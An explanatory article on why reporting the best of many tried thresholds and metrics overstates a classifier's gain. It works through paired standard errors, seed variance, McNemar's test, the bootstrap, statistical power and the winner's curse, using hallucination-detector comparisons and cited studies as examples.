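# Reporting the best of many tried thresholds: why the gain is overstated and how to check it

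## Thresholds, metrics and the result that gets reported

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or scans with and without a tumour. Researchers who propose a new classifier usually run it and an older one on the same test items and publish the difference in performance. They must first choose a threshold, which is the score an item needs to count as spam, for example, and a metric, which is the formula that sums up the correct and incorrect results. Neither choice has a single right answer, so many researchers try several of each. If they then publish only the combination that gave the new method its largest gain, the published gain is too high on average, because that combination came first partly by luck. A gain of one or two percentage points found this way may be due entirely to luck. The problem occurs in medicine, in anomaly detection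 (the search for rare and unusual events in data) and in the testing of language models.

### From a score to a decision

A detector is a program that tries to flag the wrong answers a language model gives to factual questions. It gives each answer a score, which is higher when the answer looks more doubtful. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors. One uses the probabilities that the language model gave to the words of its answer. The other three need the model to answer the same question five more times. The simplest of these measures how much the wording of the first answer overlaps with the wording of the extra ones. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. SelfCheckGPT-NLI takes the share of the five extra answers that contradict the first.

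To turn a score such as 0.8 into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the cut-off above which the decision is positive. "Positive" means only that the detector flags the item. With a threshold of 0.70, SelfCheckGPT-NLI flags an answer when at least four of the five extra answers contradict it; at 0.50, three are enough. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. The filter sends both to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first if it is 0.95.

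A higher threshold generally means fewer flags of both kinds, deserved and undeserved, so each move of the cut-off buys one thing with another. Figures from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, give an idea of the exchange rate. Their score runs the other way, since it measures how correct an answer looks, and their detector therefore flags whatever falls below the cut-off. With the cut-off at −0.02 it caught 40.4% of the wrong answers and also flagged 17.1% of the right ones. At 0 it caught 56.9% and flagged 29.7%. (They derived these percentages from smooth curves fitted to the scores; they did not count them item by item.)

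Which of the two cut-offs is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless flag. The programming library scikit-learn uses 0.5 by default when a classifier outputs probabilities, but its developers warn in *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* that this is a poor choice for most uses. In their insurance example, the best cut-off is around 0.02. Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting AUROC, a number between 0.5 (no better than guessing) and 1.0 that measures how well the scores rank wrong answers above right ones across all thresholds, but anyone who puts the detector to use still has to pick one.

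Researchers commonly run a sweep, scoring the same system at a series of thresholds to see how much the result changes. Sometimes it changes little. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used two cut-offs of 0.5, one for the detector's scores and one for the labels that define the right answer, and moved each in turn to 0.45 and 0.55. The result shifted by at most 1.66 percentage points on four of the five benchmarks, and by up to 3.37 on the fifth, a set of finance questions. The researchers concluded that their evaluation is not sensitive to the exact thresholds. That is reasonable if the systems they compare are ten points apart. If the systems are two points apart, shifts of this size are as large as the difference being measured, and they could change the comparison unless both systems shift together.

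### Four metrics from one table of counts

Once the threshold is in place, every item falls into one of four groups. Say the test has 1,000 questions, of which the language model answered 600 wrongly and 400 rightly. At a threshold of 0.70 a detector might produce these counts:

| | Answer is wrong | Answer is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 420 | 80 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 320 | 500 |
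| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The 420 wrong answers that the detector flagged are true positives, and the 180 it did not flag are false negatives. The 80 right answers it flagged are false positives, and the 320 it did not flag are true negatives.

A metric is a formula that turns such decisions into a performance figure. Four are in common use, and Google defines them as follows. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here (420 + 320) / 1,000 = 74.0%. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, 420 / 500 = 84.0%. Recall is the share of the wrong answers that the detector caught, 420 / 600 = 70.0%. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the lower of the two:

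F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.84 × 0.70 / (0.84 + 0.70) = 76.4%

All four metrics use the same four counts, but they measure different things. A doctor who screens for tumours cares most about recall, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second test. Accuracy can be nearly worthless when one class is rare. If 1% of items are positive, a program that never flags anything scores 99%. F1 can also mislead. A detector that flagged all 1,000 answers in the table would have a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 75.0%, only 1.4 points below the real detector's. Its accuracy would be 60%, fourteen points below the real detector's. Because a researcher can defend any of the four metrics in good faith, it is easy to choose among them after seeing the results.

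A setting is one combination of threshold, metric and any other choice at which researchers could report a result. Those other choices may matter as much as the threshold. In Mittal and Mittal's comparison of four detectors, semantic entropy had the lowest AUROC on one small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the highest on another, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have published either ranking, depending on the model. Neither ranking is reliable, however. The models answered only 12 and 5 of their 200 questions correctly, and Mittal and Mittal could not statistically distinguish any detector from the runners-up on the same model.

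### Two detectors, forty cells

Now add a rival. The table of counts belongs to an older detector, and a group of researchers has built a newer one. They run both on the same 1,000 answers. They sweep ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and at each threshold they compute accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for both detectors. Ten thresholds times four metrics gives a grid of 40 cells, and each cell holds one number, the gain of the newer detector over the older. At 0.70 the results are:

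| Metric at threshold 0.70 | Older detector | Newer detector | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 76.1% | +2.1 |
| Precision | 84.0% | 86.0% | +2.0 |
| Recall | 70.0% | 71.8% | +1.8 |
| F1 | 76.4% | 78.3% | +1.9 |

The accuracy gain at 0.70 is the largest in the 40 cells. In the paper, the researchers write "accuracy up 2.1 points at threshold 0.70" and leave out the other 39.

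Both detectors face the same cut-off in every cell, but the comparison may still be unfair, because 0.70 on one program's scale may be a much stricter demand than 0.70 on another's. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a paper on classifiers for tables of data, a new method appeared to improve F1 on a diabetes dataset by 0.089, or 8.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true gain) well above zero. The gain vanished when the researchers let the older method choose its own threshold too, using data from the source population rather than the test population. The gain came from an unequal comparison, so more test items would not have corrected it. The invented example assumes that the two detectors' scores mean the same thing at every threshold, which avoids this problem.

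A percentage point is the unit of an absolute difference between two percentages, while a relative change in per cent compares that difference with the starting value. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives the example of inflation dropping from 3% to 2%, which is a fall of one percentage point, or 33.3%. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) lowers an accuracy of 75% to 65% and calls this a 10% bias, although it is a fall of ten percentage points, or 13.3% in relative terms. For the two detectors, a rise from 74.0% to 76.1% is a gain of 2.1 percentage points, or 2.8% in relative terms. The researchers could also describe the same 21 items as a drop in mistakes from 260 to 239 and report 8% fewer errors.

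The published gain of 21 items is a net figure. At a threshold of 0.70, both detectors are right on 700 answers and both are wrong on 199. Only one is right on the remaining 101, about 10% of the test, with the newer detector right on 61 and the older on 40. If eleven of those 61 had gone to the older detector instead, it would have finished one item ahead. On a test of this size, chance alone can move a surplus like this by roughly a percentage point. The same estimate applies at the other thresholds, assuming the detectors differ on about 10% of the items there too.

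### Items for choosing and items for measuring

The researchers used the same 1,000 items to find the best cell in the grid and to measure the gain they reported from it. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers keep these two jobs apart. They choose a setting on a selection set, then measure the result on a held-out set, which is used only for measurement and contains no items that played a part in the choice. In the invented example, the whole test is a selection set, and there is no held-out set.

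Researchers have long made this separation when training classifiers. In the holdout method, as Raschka describes it, they set aside part of their labelled data at random, typically a third, train the program on the rest, and use the reserved part once. They use it only once because a test set stands in for unseen data, and it no longer does so after a researcher has made choices by looking at it. The developers of scikit-learn apply the same reasoning to thresholds. They advise never tuning the threshold on the data that trained the classifier, and using a new validation set if the classifier is already trained. Following that advice gives a researcher a clean selection set, but it does not by itself provide a held-out set, because the validation items were used to choose the threshold.

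An error can also leave the choice of a winner unaffected but make its measured accuracy wrong. Raschka's example has three programs with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. Subtracting ten points from each leaves their order unchanged, so estimates that are all too low by the same amount still identify the best program. But they put its accuracy at 65%, which is wrong. Similarly, the researchers with the two detectors may well have picked a sensible threshold, and 0.70 could be a good setting for the newer detector. The problem would be the figure of 2.1 points, because they took it from a cell that they picked for being high.

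A reader could judge this much better with the full grid, but the single sentence in the paper does not show that there was one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators who refine a test procedure over several rounds to document what they changed in each round, why, and how it affected the results. This request is aimed at prompts and scoring rubrics, but it also makes sense for a sweep, and a table of 40 gains would fit on half a page.

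The number of cells matters because statistical tests, like detectors, can produce false positives. In a test, a false positive means declaring a difference between two methods where there is none. Each test conventionally carries a 5% risk of this, so someone who runs 100 tests on methods that do not differ should expect about five false positives. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Because of it, one impressive result out of many deserves less trust than the same result from a single test planned in advance.

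The reader of the paper has only one sentence to go on, which reports a precise-looking lead of 2.1 points at a threshold that seems ordinary. Would the newer detector still be ahead by close to 2.1 points on another thousand answers from the same language model, with the threshold again at 0.70?

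## How much a single comparison varies by chance

Even if the researchers had chosen accuracy and a threshold of 0.70 before seeing any results, and had run the two detectors once on the 1,000 answers, the gain of 2.1 points would still be only an estimate. The 1,000 answers are a sample of those the language model could have produced, and another thousand would have given a somewhat different gain. If both detectors learn from examples, training them again would produce slightly different detectors and so a different gain, even on the same answers.

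### Noise from the test items

Each answer scores +1 if only the newer detector is right, −1 if only the older one is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The gain, d, is the average of the 1,000 scores, (61 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.021.

How far this average would move from one sample to the next depends on how widely the single scores spread around it. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which equals the average of the squared scores minus the square of their average. A squared score is 1 wherever exactly one detector is right and 0 everywhere else, so the average of the squares is q, the share of items on which the detectors differ in correctness. The variance of one score is therefore q − d². Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gain and the gain that unlimited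 data would give:

standard error = √((q − d²) / n)

The detectors differ on 101 of the 1,000 answers, so q is about 0.10 and the standard error is √((0.10 − 0.00044) / 1,000) = 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point. The d² term (0.00044) hardly matters when the gain is this small, and many researchers leave it out.

The formula does not include the detectors' accuracy, because an answer that is easy or hard for both of them adds nothing to the difference. If the researchers had tested each detector on its own set of 1,000 answers, one set might have been easier than the other, and the standard error would have been 1.9 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open language models with each other on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in all. The formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

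A q of 0.10 is realistic. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version that needs less memory. The median q was 0.12, and the middle half of the values ranged from about 0.06 to 0.23. On 1,000 items, that range gives standard errors of 0.8 to 1.5 points. Readers cannot work out q from the two accuracies. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

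A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which for the two detectors means from 0.1 to 4.1 points. If many teams each drew a fresh set of 1,000 answers and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gain. In practice, the share is not always close to 95%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) checked several kinds of interval on 24 medical-imaging tasks and found that they needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases to be reliable, depending on the task and the metric. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

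The formula assumes that the items are independent, but questions on the same subject often are not. Kotawala compared two neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. One led the other by 6.6 points, and if the questions were independent, 432 of them would be enough to detect that lead. But the lead came largely from particular subjects, and after allowing for this, Kotawala estimated that 13,621 questions were needed, more than the benchmark has. If the 1,000 answers in the detector test covered only about ten topics, the true standard error could be well above 1.0 point.

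### Noise from training

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs with the same seed can give identical results. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a 163-million-parameter language model twice, more than a month apart and on different machines, and got bit-for-bit identical weights. This confirmed that the code was reproducible, but did not show what another seed would have produced.

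Whether to include variation between seeds in the calculation depends on the claim. A hospital that buys one finished program will use that exact program, so only the noise from the test items matters. Researchers who say their *method* gives better programs are making a claim about every program it might produce, so variation between seeds matters too. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* distinguishes testing a prediction rule from testing a training procedure in this way. It also summarises work by Bouthillier and colleagues, who in 2021 reran five tasks while changing arbitrary choices such as the starting weights and the data order. Henderson and colleagues had raised the problem of such variation in 2018 for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error.

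Suppose each detector's accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The variances of independent sources of noise add. With one run of each detector, the seeds contribute 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 and the items contribute 1.0² = 1.00, so the combined standard error is √2.28 ≈ 1.5 points. If the researchers train each detector five times and average the results, the seeds' contribution falls to 1.28 / 5 = 0.26 and the standard error to 1.1 points. More runs cannot bring it below 1.0, because every run is tested on the same 1,000 answers.

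| Sources of noise in the calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for a gain of 2.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Items only | 1.0 | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Items and seeds, one run of each detector | 1.5 | −0.9 to 5.1 |
| Items and seeds, five runs of each detector | 1.1 | −0.1 to 4.3 |

Only the interval that ignores variation between seeds excludes zero. The other two are, if anything, too narrow, because they treat 0.8 as known. Estimating it from a few runs requires a multiplier larger than 1.96. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses 4.30 for intervals from three seeds.

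*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, gives the rule that two single runs must differ by more than 2.77 seed standard deviations (1.96 × √2) before the difference exceeds what seeds alone would usually produce. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, that is 2.2 points. The newer detector's lead over the older one does not exceed that, so retraining the same detector with a different seed could produce a difference just as large.

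The 0.8 is an invented figure, and real ones can be much larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, further trained a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The accuracy scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the sampling error of a 1,000-item test at ±3.4 points and concluded that the variation from training was roughly twice as large. Every difference between training recipes that they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7 points between their best and worst runs, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

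Their noise was also skewed. Two runs landed near 76, while the third did badly on logic questions and in 41% of cases never produced the final answer line that the prompt asked for. That looks more like an occasional bad run than even scatter, and a formula based on standard deviations describes it poorly. Three runs are also weak evidence for "twice as large", since by the researchers' own calculation the true standard deviation could lie anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points. Confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds for each recipe, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points about 40, but they did not have the resources for either.

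*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) tested models that compare sentences in ancient languages. Over three seeds, the standard deviations ran from 0.013 to 0.029, depending on the metric, and the 95% intervals for the choice of test sentences extended 0.01 to 0.03 to either side. The paper calls the two comparable, but a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. Comparing standard deviations with standard errors, the seed noise was again around twice the item noise.

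Thomas had found six changes to the training recipe that each improved the language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by between 0.3% and 2%. He wondered whether these gains were noise. Retraining the unchanged recipe with two other random seeds lowered the loss by 0.018 and 0.038, while one of the six changes, gradient clipping, which limits the size of single training steps, had lowered it by only 0.014. The original run was the worst of the seven different results Thomas got from the unchanged recipe, so all six changes had been compared with an unlucky baseline.

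Thomas then varied the starting weights and the later random choices separately, and concluded that most of the noise came from the starting weights. The published losses only weakly support this. Two of the three standard deviations in the post were calculated without dividing by the number of runs. Recalculated from the losses with the standard formula, they are about 0.009 for the starting weights and 0.006 for the later choices. With three runs each, these are too close to show which source adds more noise. The largest improvement, 0.090 from adjusting the size of the training steps during the run, is much larger than either standard deviation.

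Some compression methods use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model. Like the random seed, the choice of sample can decide which method ranks higher. Singh applied two methods to the same models and tested them in eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five, drawing a different sample from the same source changed which method did better.

Researchers who guess the noise can also overestimate it and dismiss real gains. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), an experiment on small language models, a single-seed estimate put the noise in the loss at 0.0102, while repeated runs gave 0.0036. When repeated training takes too much compute, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, suggest measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last saved versions of the model within one run. They found this highly correlated with the variation between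 seeds. But correlated quantities can differ in size, so the shortcut is probably better for identifying noisy benchmarks than for putting an error bar on a particular gain.

### Testing the difference

McNemar's test is the standard way to decide whether two programs differ when every result is either right or wrong. It leaves out the 899 answers on which both detectors were right or both were wrong. If the detectors are equally good, each of the other 101 answers is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 101 such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 61 to 40. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c) = 441 / 101 = 4.37, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.037. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. People often misread the p-value as the chance that the detectors are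 equally good.

Because the counts are whole numbers, many researchers use a slightly stricter formula, (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), which gives a p-value of 0.047 here. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies this version when the two methods differ on at least 25 items, and an exact coin-toss calculation when they differ on fewer. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, follows the same rule. If one of the 61 answers had gone to the older detector instead, the p-value would have been 0.073, and the difference would no longer be significant at the 0.05 level. Kotawala found a similar real case, in which two language models scored 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The simple formula gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact calculation gave 0.054.

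Unlike McNemar's test, the bootstrap gives a confidence interval and works for precision and F1, which are not averages of right-or-wrong scores. The researchers draw 1,000 items at random from their 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate the gain on this new set, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the gains as the confidence interval. Each item keeps the results of both detectors, so the comparison stays paired. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the bootstrap's false positive rate was within one percentage point of the intended 5%.

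A bootstrap over test items alone leaves out the variation between seeds. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes a two-level version. Each repetition randomly draws training runs for each method, then one set of test items that all the drawn runs share. Resampling the seeds as well can change the conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) reports a gain of 0.0037 with five seeds. When the researchers averaged the seeds and resampled only the households, the interval ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they also resampled the seeds, it ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported finding no effect.

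The same researchers point out that agreement between five seeds is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the newer method wins with all five, a common two-sided rank-based test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. Five comparisons can turn out 32 ways, and one method wins all five in two of them, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 / 32 = 0.0625.

Few papers include any such test. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical-imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the papers on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in an image) tested for statistical significance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) similarly reports that most papers on compressed language models give only accuracy figures.

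### How small a gain a test can detect

A real gain can fail to reach significance because the test is too small. Power is the probability of a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To be significant, a measured gain must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the measurement to get that far in 80% of repetitions, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors out. The smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is therefore about

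2.80 × √(q / n)

For the two detectors this is 2.8 points. If the newer detector were truly 2.1 points better, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only a little more than half the time. Detecting a gain of 2.1 points with 80% power would take about 1,800 answers, and detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 7,900.

Many published tests are too small to support the gains that people infer from them. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of programs that answer questions about videos, two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 items in its main test, uses a stricter significance level of 1%. Its five best systems differ from each other on only 3.6% of the items on average, but the smallest detectable difference is still 3.6 points, which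 is more than the largest gap between any two of them, 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 items, and the researchers decline to rank the systems by language.

Kotawala applied the 80% standard to the 40 comparisons of open language models. None of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met it. Between 2 and 5 points, six out of ten did, and above 5 points all of them did. Falling short means that the benchmark is too small to separate the two models reliably, not that they are equally good. Showing that they are about equal takes a different test, in which the researchers state in advance how large a difference they would still accept. In one of Singh's comparisons, two methods differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 questions, but one was right and the other wrong on 9.1% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 8.5%. Singh calculated that it would take 2,730 questions to show that the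 two are within 2 points of each other.

In medical imaging, the typical test set is too small to support the typical claimed gain. Christodoulou and colleagues found that the classification papers had a median gain in accuracy of one point (0.01) and a median test set of 500 images. With a q of 0.10, the standard error would be 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain. They also estimated for each paper the probability that the best method was not really better than the runner-up. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers. The papers do not report how often the methods agree on single images, so the researchers estimated this from other data. Varying the estimate changed the results little. They calculated that a classification paper needs at least eight times the usual 500 images to support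 a gain of one point.

Competitions give a more direct check, because the organisers score each entry on two test sets, a public one during the competition and a private one at the end. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, used the changes between the two scores to measure noise in eight competitions on the website Kaggle, and compared it with the winner's margin over the entry at the top-10% mark. The noise was larger than the margin in five competitions, and in a sixth, scores dropped on the private set by more than the margin. The winner's lead exceeded the noise in only the other two. The margin over the runner-up, which decides the prize, can only be smaller.

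Low power also makes significant results too large, because only a lucky measurement reaches significance. In the detector test, a gain must be at least about 2 points to be significant, so if the true gain were 1 point, every significant gain would be at least about double the truth. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) examines an extreme case. An earlier experiment had found that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the share of visitors who clicked from 7.2% to 11.2%, a relative increase of 55%. That experiment had 919 visits and a p-value of 0.037, the same as the uncorrected p-value for the two detectors.

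Kohavi and colleagues ran three new experiments on a theme park's website and two Norwegian shopping sites, with about 2.8 million, 2.2 million and 1.9 million users. The relative increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. They also calculated that the original experiment, with 919 visits, had a 3% chance of detecting a true 2% increase in clicks, which is a generous assumption for a change like rounding corners. A significant result would have overstated that increase by a factor of about 28 on average. The websites and buttons were not the same as in the original, but that is unlikely to explain results that differ by a factor of 75 or more.

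All these calculations assume that the researchers fixed the setting before they saw its result. If they had, 0.1 to 4.1 points would be a fair interval for the noise from the items, and −0.9 to 5.1 points for items and seeds together. But they looked at 40 gains and took the largest. The formula doesn't account for this, because q, d and n are the same whether accuracy at 0.70 was the only cell they calculated or the best of 40. An ordinary interval is centred on 2.1 points either way.

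## Why the highest of many noisy scores is too high

Suppose the newer detector is no better than the older one at any threshold or on any metric. The true gain in each of the 40 cells is then zero, but the measured gains scatter around zero because of noise from the test items. A cell has the highest measured gain only if its error is large and positive. Researchers who report that cell's gain therefore overstate the true gain, and the average overstatement is called the winner's curse.

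The overstatement is easiest to calculate if we assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve), with a standard error of 1.0 point in every cell. Independence means that luck in one cell doesn't make luck in another more likely. This isn't true of a sweep over the same answers, but it is a useful worst case to start from.

### How far the maximum lies above the truth

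Someone who tries two equally good settings and reports the better score overstates the result by 0.56 standard errors on average, if the errors in the two scores are independent and normal. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The errors have mean zero, so the expected value of the larger error is half the expected distance between them. If each error has a standard error of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected distance is 2/√π ≈ 1.13, and half of that is 0.56.

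For K cells, let Φ(x) be the chance that one error lies below x. The chance that all K errors lie below x, and so that the largest does, is Φ(x)^K. No simple formula gives the average of the largest error, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares a dozen ways of computing it, supplies a table of exact values. Multiplying by the standard error then gives the size of the curse:

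expected overstatement = standard error × factor for K

| Settings tried (K) | Exact factor | Approximation √(2 ln K) | Approximation too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 33% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 2.72 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |

If none of the 40 settings had a true gain, the best would still show about +2.2 points on average, close to the +2.1 the paper reports. Most of this overstatement comes from the first ten settings, which add 1.5 points, while the next thirty add only 0.6.

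Many researchers use the upper bound √(2 ln K) instead of the exact factor. For any positive number t, exp(t × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all K errors, and that sum averages K × exp(t²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so t times the expected largest error is at most ln K + t²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that minimizes the bound gives √(2 ln K).

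So the expression is an upper bound, and a loose one when K is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that it works as an approximation only for large K. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated searches over 3 to 50 variants of a system and found that the overstatement grew roughly as the expression predicts but stayed below it. For the 40 cells, the expression gives a winner's curse of 2.7 points, more than half a point too high.

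### How often luck alone reaches 2.1 points

The same problem looks different when expressed as a false-positive rate. A single cell with no true gain has a 1.79% chance of an error at least 2.1 standard errors above zero. (This is about half the p-value of 0.037 from McNemar's test, which also counts equally large errors in the other direction.) The chance that all K cells stay below 2.1 is (1 − 0.0179)^K, so the chance that at least one gets there is

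1 − (1 − 0.0179)^K

Even if the newer detector had no advantage, a grid of 10 independent cells would have about a 17% chance of containing a gain as large as the one in the paper, and a grid of 40 would have about a 51% chance.

*Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates the effect with coin tosses. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give 15 or more heads about 2% of the time, but in 100 rounds of twenty tosses, the chance that at least one round does so is 88%. If 1,000 programs each predict twenty tosses, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right, which is an accuracy of at least 90% on a task where no program can expect to do better than 50%.

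The number of attempts can also determine which of two systems appears better. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* gave two equally good systems different numbers of variants to try and reported the best score of each. The system with more variants had the higher reported score 71 to 88% of the time.

Both the 2.2 points and the 51% are worst cases if the errors are unrelated or tend to go the same way. If all 40 cells had the same error, the grid would amount to a single comparison, and picking the highest score would not inflate the result. The errors in the real grid are somewhere between unrelated and identical, because neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same answers.

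### When the true gains differ

In practice, the settings are rarely all equally good. The newer detector might have a true advantage at strict thresholds and none at loose ones, so some of the variation in the grid would be real. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains across the cells, and e the standard error of each measurement. Suppose for now that the true gains average zero and follow a normal distribution. Each measured gain is a true gain plus an independent error, so the measured gains have a variance of s² + e².

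The best prediction of a true gain from a measured one is a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the measured gain. The covariance is s², because the error has nothing to do with the true gain. This gives

expected true gain = measured gain × s² / (s² + e²)

This fraction, called a shrinkage factor, is the share of the variation between cells that comes from real differences. With s = 0.5 and e = 1.0 points, the factor is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, so a measured gain of 2.1 points shrinks to about 0.4 points.

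The result depends heavily on s. If the true gains had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the estimated true gain would be 1.05 points, half the measured gain. With a standard deviation of 2.0 it would be 1.7 points. Researchers can estimate s, as Hu and Tang do in their setting, by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the measured gains. This requires the whole grid, so a reader who sees only the top cell can't do it. If the 40 measured gains had a standard deviation of 1.1 points and independent errors, s would be √(1.21 − 1.00), or about 0.46.

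The missing cells also matter because readers need them to work out the average gain over the grid. The formula pulls the measured gain towards zero only because the true gains were assumed to average zero. If the measured gains averaged 1.2 points over the whole grid, the same factor would pull the top cell towards 1.2, and the estimate would be 1.2 + 0.2 × (2.1 − 1.2) = 1.4 points. A top cell of 2.1 is therefore far more believable when the other cells also show solid gains than when they scatter around zero. The average has an error of its own, which does not cancel out when all the cells use the same answers.

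Oddly, K does not appear in the shrinkage factor. With s = 0.5, a measured gain of 2.1 points shrinks to 0.4 whether it was the only cell that anyone calculated or the best of 40. What K changes is how often such a figure turns up. The measured gains have a standard deviation of √1.25 = 1.12, so a single cell reaches 2.1 only about 3% of the time. The best of 40 independent cells averages 1.12 × 2.16 = 2.4 points, of which a fifth, about 0.5, is real. For independent errors, Hu and Tang's general formula reduces to

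expected overstatement = e² / √(s² + e²) × factor for K

which is 1.9 points here. That is a little less than the 2.2 points for equally good cells, since a cell with a true advantage now needs less luck to win. If s is much larger than e, the overstatement almost disappears.

### A good choice with a poor score

When analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, that option should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Harrison and March wrote about this kind of disappointment in 1984, in an article on decisions and the surprises that follow them. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it the name that many fields now use. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a similar article, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees",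 which appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and had collected three citations in twenty years. Both articles used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how widely the true values vary and shrinks each estimate accordingly.

Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. The estimates had a standard deviation of 1, and the true values lay a fixed distance apart:

| Distance between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
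|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article, which had an error in its simulation. At a distance of 1.0, the correct disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed, so the curse fades much more slowly than they had thought.

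At a distance of 1.0, choosing the option with the highest estimate is a good policy, because it finds the best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a blind guess. But the winning estimate is still too high by more than half a standard deviation on average. The highest score can therefore be a good way to choose an option even when it overstates how much to expect from that option.

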